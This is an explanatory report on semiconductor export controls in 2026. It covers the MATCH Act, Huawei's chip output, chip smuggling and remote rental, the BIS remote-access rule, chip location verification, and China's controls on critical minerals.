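American toolmakers have long complained that foreign competitors can sell and repair equipment in China that American companies cannot. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would make allied countries follow American rules. According to a summary by Senate Democrats, the bill would have the Commerce Department list "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot build, such as immersion lithography machines, and ban its sale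 or servicing anywhere in the country. It would also cut off all facilities of five Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, from foreign equipment and technical support.

Allies would have 150 days to match these controls. If they did not, BIS would have to extend its jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. That would cover ASML, whose machines use light sources made in San Diego. The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales, because it would apply to the machines Chinese factories have stockpiled. The act would also write the controls into law, whereas an administration can change the present ones whenever it likes, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out.

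The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise," according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France and three other countries backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on controls instead of imposing them and that European controls had no leaks, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the bill would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

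On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) said the act might be delayed, but the final defense bill kept it. The approach resembles the pressure on SWIFT in 2018, when American threats succeeded despite European objections. It would probably work on ASML too, but maintaining equipment controls requires Dutch and Japanese officials to cooperate for years, and they would then have less reason to do so.

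### What Huawei and SMIC can make

SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI chips, the Ascend series. Its densest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density through 2030 because it has no EUV machines and China is unlikely to build its own before then. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

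Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yield, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) that work. Huawei's designs give a clue. Its 2025 chip, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. The Ascend 950, its 2026 flagship, has two of about 400. If defects land at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Allowing for dies lost at the edge, each wafer would provide about 1.8 times as much working silicon in the smaller size. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank the dies. Many of the 910C's came from TSMC, and SMIC has to make more of the new ones.

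Huawei gave up some speed in exchange. The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, while Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100 in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish, so Epoch AI estimated the company's 2026 output by adding up the memory it could get. The last column of the table multiplies Epoch AI's unit counts by those speeds.

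| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Speed relative to H100 | Output in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, both Chinese | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 | 40,000 |
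| Total | 1,500,000 | | | about 860,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so it estimates Huawei's share at below 4%. The share would be 6% at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but that figure may not be independent of Epoch AI's total, half of which comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR. Wing VC's much lower estimate is close to what Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM alone could support.

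Some American claims put Huawei further behind Nvidia than these numbers suggest. CFR, a foreign-policy institute, writes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. But by Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half.

Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. After that, chip production depends on HBM from CXMT, XMC and smugglers. The research firm SemiAnalysis projects that CXMT will make 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month two years later. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of that memory and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. On those assumptions, Chinese HBM would be enough for AI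 chips equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, when Nvidia could produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million.

Epoch AI attributes that gap to both memory supply and chip performance. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times and the gap in computation per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a combined gap of about 100 times. More Chinese memory would therefore help less each year unless Huawei also gets faster processors. These forecasts rely on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, and a breakthrough at CXMT would change them. However, Epoch AI finds that even smuggling in ten times the domestic HBM supply in 2028 would bring Huawei to only 11% of Nvidia's output.

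Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's fastest network connects 72 chips in a rack, and any two of them can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans a system of 8,192 chips for the end of 2026, in which data between distant chips has to cross shared links that may be congested. Its performance will depend heavily on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system will perform.

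The 950DT compares better with Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth than on computing speed. The B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the bandwidth. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. As with the H20, that bandwidth helps most in running trained models.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

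One of China's largest AI data centers is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated its computing power for Epoch AI from satellite images, since Huawei does not disclose it. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the servers inside can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI servers. That left four apparently complete buildings, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

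Epoch AI then checked satellite images for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. Others showed colored ghost images around the fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording. Three of the four buildings, with 170 megawatts between them, were operating by August 2026, and Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in December (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

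To estimate the number of chips from each building's power, Cottier and Bye identified the models Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent in computing power to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, because nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the computing power of the central estimate and about eight times that of the top of the range.

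The researchers searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One more building is under construction at Horinger, and Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but is short of chips. Horinger alone had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March.

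### DeepSeek on Ascend

In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, along with measurements from live traffic. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input. Half got the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then continued at 138 tokens per second. According to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026), DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices.

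Those are good speeds for a commercial service, but most of the 98,000 tokens handled in 277 milliseconds had been processed earlier. DeepSeek saves the results of earlier calculations and reuses them when a conversation continues. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input came from this cache, which leaves about 2,800 new tokens per request. DeepSeek did not release all of the caching and scheduling software, so another company could not reproduce the service from the code alone. The measurements cover only two hours, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026), and DeepSeek gave no figures for Nvidia chips under the same load. The results show that Ascend chips can serve a popular model well, but not whether Nvidia chips would do so more cheaply.

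Training on Chinese chips has gone less smoothly. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team reportedly used 1,000 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less computing power than creating one. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it went further and trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips (Tech Buzz China, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*).

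Even if Ascend chips only run finished models, they help with training indirectly. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told 科技日报 that each service moved to domestic chips frees advanced chips for developing new models. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

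### Did the controls cause this progress?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2026 that American controls had pushed Chinese companies toward Huawei and that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). BIS argued in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. Both had an interest in what they claimed, since Huang was selling chips and BIS was defending its policy, but the dates mostly support BIS. The Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States added it to the Entity List, and SMIC was already making 7-nanometer chips when the United States imposed the October 2022 controls.

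Huang's claim about customers is better supported. Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them freely, and a chip designer needs demanding users to find the faults in its software. Those users turned to Huawei because of the controls and because the Chinese government discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20.

His argument works less well for machines and memory. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But Huawei's best chip at the time contained TSMC processors and South Korean memory. Replacing those parts is now Huawei's main difficulty, which suggests that the equipment and HBM controls have held down its output more than they have stimulated it. That could change as Chinese toolmakers improve. BIS acknowledged in the same 2024 rule that China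 was responding to the restrictions by funding its own equipment makers, and the restrictions also give those companies customers among Chinese factories that cannot buy foreign machines.

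## Smuggled chips, rented computing power and the 2026 remote-access rule

Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, so Chinese companies keep finding ways to use Nvidia chips that the US government will not let them import. Smugglers bring some into China, subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy others abroad, and many Chinese developers rent them in foreign data centers. Until November 2026, American law made it a crime to smuggle these chips into China but allowed Chinese developers to rent the same chips abroad.

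### What was legal, and when

| Route | Where the chips are | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | China | Illegal without a license since October 2022 for the A100 and H100, October 2023 for the H800 and April 2025 for the H20 |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's subsidiary | A third country | License required since November 17, 2023 |
| Rental from a non-Chinese owner | A third country | Generally legal until November 19, 2026. Suppliers of chips to large rental sites now need a license |

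For a year, it was unclear whether overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a license for advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved much of the 2023 license requirement to another part of the regulations. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule that May, exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said in guidance on May 31, 2026, that the requirement had never lapsed and covered every destination outside the United States. By that reading, a Malaysian company with a parent in Beijing had needed a license for an H100 all along. The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

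Renting computing power was legal because BIS did not count it as an export. A developer in Hangzhou who logs in to a data center in Malaysia sends data and receives results, and no chip crosses a border. In two opinions that predate large language models, issued in 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

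By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). A trained model is a file, so a company can copy it to China and run it there. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times in 2026 that American controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. The same article describes Chinese firms installing their own server cabinets in Southeast Asia. If a firm bought restricted chips for those cabinets after November 2023, it owned the chips rather than renting them, and the sale needed a license.

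These rules have a gap inside the United States itself. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad.

### How many chips reached China

Smugglers don't publish records, so researchers look for chips that left a factory but never appeared in a known data center. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model that tracks AI chips from production to destination. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, use it to conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The figure covers only chips physically in China, so it excludes those rented in other countries. It also excludes chips that Nvidia designed to fall just below the American limits.

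The Colossus supercomputer needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, which would provide somewhat more computing power than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because SemiAnalysis shares the details only with subscribers.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap could be legitimate, because Chinese customs officers record where a server was made, while Taiwanese officers record where it went next. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

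Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs, even though the average includes cheaper machines. They valued the trade at about $11 billion or more for the year. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. The prices are good evidence that the servers contain AI chips, but they do not show which chips, or whether a particular shipment had a license. Nanos and colleagues believe that even more chips reach China through the United States.

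Another method is to compare a buyer's orders with the electricity available to it. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all the data centers in Thailand together have only a few hundred. US prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, another early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

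Some smuggled chips may be rented out inside China. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of the AI compute available to China. By comparison, about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new American licenses by early November. Judging by its reported sales, Nvidia had sold perhaps twice that many, which is consistent with the report that most licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland.

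The best evidence on rented chips is how much capacity data center operators are building. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under development in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Chinese companies are only some of the customers, so this figure is an upper limit on what they could rent there.

### Megaspeed

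Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may have used more than one of these routes. It was an official Nvidia partner and reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The rentals were legal if Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned.

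There are reasons to ask whether it was. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. But the legal test is where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which neither the loan nor the directors' location establishes.

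The smuggling allegation rests mainly on an audit. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia tried to locate Megaspeed's chips. It found about 86,000 but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

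Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. It is unclear how many of the chips, if any, were Megaspeed's. Singapore police investigated her and found insufficient evidence of offenses relating to Megaspeed, according to a headline accompanying The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

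The Commerce Department was the first to investigate Megaspeed. Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials in charge to ask about the case, and the Justice Department later took it over. This order of events does not show that the contact was improper or caused the transfer.

US authorities also concluded that the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, which the Chinese government denies. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Huang, and he resigned on November 12. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump publicly asked it to. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump also urged Nvidia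 to continue its internal investigation of export-control compliance. Several congressional investigations are still open.

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and that a "complicated and vast" supply chain had leaks. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia had built a business in which it did not need to know where its chips went. In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%.

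Nvidia's position in the supply chain therefore gave the US government a weaker panopticon effect than one might expect. Nvidia knew which customers it had billed but could not readily locate 50,000 chips belonging to one of its own partners.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS released the remote-access rule in mid-November, a few days after Huang resigned, and it took effect on November 19. The rule puts the license requirement on the chip and does not declare that renting one out is an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports a restricted chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

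The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. It covers companies headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and in other countries under US arms embargoes. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese.

Computing power is significant when its combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

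A data center can provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, before the rule applies. For B200s, the limit is 333 chips. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At 36,000 per chip, the TPP of a full rack is about 2.6 million, so a fifth rack would put the data center over the threshold.

That is a small amount by the standards of large AI developers. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries order more than twice as much every year without counting it toward the national cap. The smaller amount is still enough for some serious work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 757 H800s could supply in five months. A developer could not keep up with the leading companies this way, because it would also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

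The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers" to keep operators from staying below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large cloud companies connect their sites in a similar way. An operator with 500 H100s for Chinese customers in each of two linked buildings would be over the limit. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS, which are due by January 19, 2027.

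The rule still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a data center in Jakarta first serves Indonesian customers and later rents computing power above the threshold to Chinese ones, the change of use requires a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

BIS also began requiring licenses for all sales of restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying companies with an American parent can still receive chips there without a license if the exporter reports the sale. This part of the rule targets smuggling as well as rental. It would have covered Megaspeed's purchases even if Megaspeed had intended to serve only Singaporean customers. Within weeks, Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the four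 Southeast Asian countries, according to a press report that Nanos and colleagues cite.

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions." BIS cannot remove chips already installed in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from buying the next generation. Shortly before the rule appeared, Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad, according to three unnamed people in a Reuters report described in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Because the deadline also applies to existing services, any contracts they signed may have gained them only three months.

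### Objections to the rule

The main legal dispute is over whether earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely were legal. BIS made statements on this alongside its new requirements, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements "significant but contestable." If BIS treated such projects as violations, their owners could answer that its opinions of 2009 and 2014 had allowed the rentals. That defense would be good for a company that only rented out computing power, but weaker for one whose Chinese tenant had really bought the chips through a front company, since the subsidiary requirement dates from 2023.

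The rule's authorship has also drawn criticism. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Congress gave the Commerce Department, which issued this rule, the power to make export controls, and exempted those controls from most of the law on how agencies must make rules. The unusual authorship alone is therefore unlikely to persuade a court to overturn the rule.

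Congress could remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly let BIS regulate remote access directly instead of through chip sales.

Patel and colleagues object to the policy more than to its legal basis. They argue that renting to Chinese developers sends profits to American companies and lets the US government observe those developers and cut them off almost instantly. The United States loses these advantages if the developers move to chips inside China. The argument is strong for American cloud companies such as Oracle but much weaker for a company like Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia had trouble counting. Cutting off a developer also has no effect on models it has already trained and copied to China.

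### Checking where a chip is

BIS has few officers abroad, and an inspection shows where a server was on one day. The chip itself could provide a more regular check by answering a signal. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

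maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a chip's reply reaches Singapore 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost twice as far away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Some radio links and special fibers carry signals faster, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometers away.

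A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the chip can never appear nearer to a server than it is. Delays can also affect honest owners. Cables do not run in straight lines and busy networks slow replies, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 25 milliseconds to answer, which is too long to prove that it is outside China. More servers at known locations would reduce these false alarms.

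The method depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracted it from a chip, another device in Malaysia could respond in the chip's place. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, although the seller would then know to look for the chips that didn't respond. The test doesn't help against rental, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced chips. The draft allowed facility inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the strictest version, a chip would have to signal its location when it came online. These options differ greatly in strength. A smuggler can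 sign a false statement, and argument over whether 50,000 chips existed continued for months after Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

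Foster's account of the basic technology is plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. But customers who choose to use such a tool have no reason to falsify a chip's location. It is fair for the association to call a system "untested" when it must withstand smugglers who physically possess the chip. Requiring such a system may also put off legal buyers, since the Chinese government already suspects that American chips contain hidden trackers.

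Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before they could connect. The US government could then refuse to renew the license of a chip it had already allowed Nvidia to sell. This would give it some of the control over chips in Shenzhen that it has over rented ones.

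## China's export controls on minerals and AI technology

The Chinese government can restrict materials used in electronics and chipmaking machines, although it cannot cut American developers off from advanced chips. Some of these markets are tiny. The world produced about 760 tons of primary gallium in 2024, worth $380 million at $500 a kilogram, or about the price of one of ASML's newest lithography machines. A cutoff can still hurt buyers because almost all of that gallium comes from China.

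### Why processing matters more than mining

Rare earths are 17 metals, most of them fairly common in the Earth's crust. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). For years the only large American mine shipped its ore concentrate to China because no American plant could process it.

The metals occur together and are chemically almost identical, which makes them hard to separate. Refiners dissolve the ore and mix the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbor. Suppose each step multiplies the ratio of two elements by 1.5. A refiner who starts with equal amounts and wants 999 parts of one to 1 part of the other needs n steps, where

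1.5ⁿ ≥ 999, so n = 18

Real plants need many more tanks, because they must limit losses and repeat the process for each pair of neighboring elements. A full separation line has hundreds of tanks, and its operators need years to learn to run it well.

Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite for aluminum, and germanium is a by-product of processing zinc ores and burning coal. After Chinese refineries installed equipment to recover gallium on a large scale, its price fell, and producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it in the 2010s. By 2023, China produced about 98% of the world's primary gallium and roughly 60% of its refined germanium.

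| Material | Use in chips, data centers and networks | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, radio chips, efficient power supplies | Radar, LEDs |
| Germanium | Core of optical fiber, some high-speed chips | Night-vision lenses, satellite solar cells |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Magnets that stay strong when hot, including those in precision motors | Electric cars, wind turbines, missiles |
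| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines | Jet engines |
| Erbium | Amplifiers in long-distance fiber cables | Medical lasers |

China also controls antimony, used in flame retardants, batteries and some military technology, and graphite, used in battery anodes (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). An AI processor is mostly silicon and copper. The AI industry depends on the controlled minerals because they are used in chipmaking machines, optical links and power supplies, so a shortage would take time to affect it.

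### The licensing system

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires licenses to export listed dual-use items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses). An exporter tells the commerce ministry who will use the goods and for what, and the ministry has 45 working days to decide. The applications also give the ministry information about foreign companies. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the ministry was asking foreign buyers of rare earths for production details and confidential customer lists. Licensing therefore gives China both chokepoint and panopticon effects, as BIS's license conditions for the H200 do for the United States.

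The rules resemble the American ones in other ways. An October 2025 notice by 商务部 (2025), the commerce ministry, lists rare-earth technology under the code 1E902, in the format that American and European control lists use. It also requires a license to export uncontrolled goods and services if the exporter knows they will substantially help someone mine or refine rare earths or make magnets abroad. This requirement applies to Chinese citizens and companies and to everyone inside China, so a Chinese engineer would need permission to repair a rare-earth refinery in Malaysia.

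The Ministry of Commerce first controlled exports from China, then extended its controls to Chinese goods after they left the country. Its December 2024 ban on sales to the United States made people in any country liable for passing the banned materials on to American buyers. In January 2026 the ministry banned all dual-use exports that would strengthen Japan's military. The next month it barred foreigners from supplying Chinese-origin dual-use items to 20 Japanese organizations, including shipbuilding and aircraft-engine subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (商务部, 2026). The Chinese lawyers 蒋, 熊 and 时 (2026), in *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, see the controls becoming more specific about their targets.

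### From gallium to foreign-made magnets

Each major step came soon after a Western measure:

- On July 3, 2023, three days after the Dutch government announced licenses for some immersion lithography machines, China announced licenses for gallium and germanium.
- On December 3, 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.
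- On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licenses for seven rare earths, among them dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain them.
- On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List to subsidiaries, China announced its widest controls so far.

The Chinese government says all of these controls are for national security and non-proliferation. Their timing suggests they were also retaliation, but a licensing system takes more than a day to design, so officials must have prepared them in advance.

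The October package added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, along with processing equipment, some battery materials and the know-how described above. It also covered goods made outside China, as the American foreign direct product rule does. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) notes that this part applied to specified rare-earth items that contained Chinese material or were made with Chinese technology. A foreign company would have needed a license from Beijing to ship such an item to another country if controlled Chinese material made up at least 0.1% of its value. One cent's worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $10 German-made magnet would have been enough. The usual American threshold for US content in foreign goods is 25%.

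Under a separate clause for chipmakers, the ministry would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometers or finer or memory chips with at least 256 layers, for the equipment that makes them, and for AI with potential military uses. BIS had set similar thresholds for Chinese factories in October 2022. The clause could have applied to nearly every supplier of Nvidia, including TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML. The ministry also planned to copy the new American rule on subsidiaries by refusing licenses to companies at least half owned by organizations on its own lists.

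It is hard to know how well Beijing could have enforced this. Chinese officials cannot easily inspect a magnet factory in Germany, and Chinese banks lack the position in world payments that makes foreign companies fear American penalties. But the ministry could have cut off supplies to any company it caught, and a magnet maker with no other source of dysprosium would have had to take that threat seriously.

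### Effects on exports, prices and factories

China exported no gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month it required export licenses for them. Shipments resumed as the commerce ministry approved applications. The price of germanium in Europe rose from just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 by September 2025, according to the price agency Fastmarkets.

Some material still reached the United States after the ban. Reuters found that American companies imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Some of this was Chinese antimony sent through third countries, much as Nvidia's chips reach China. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete halt in Chinese gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or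 about 0.01%. The effect on some companies would be much larger, because makers of infrared lenses, for example, cannot do without germanium.

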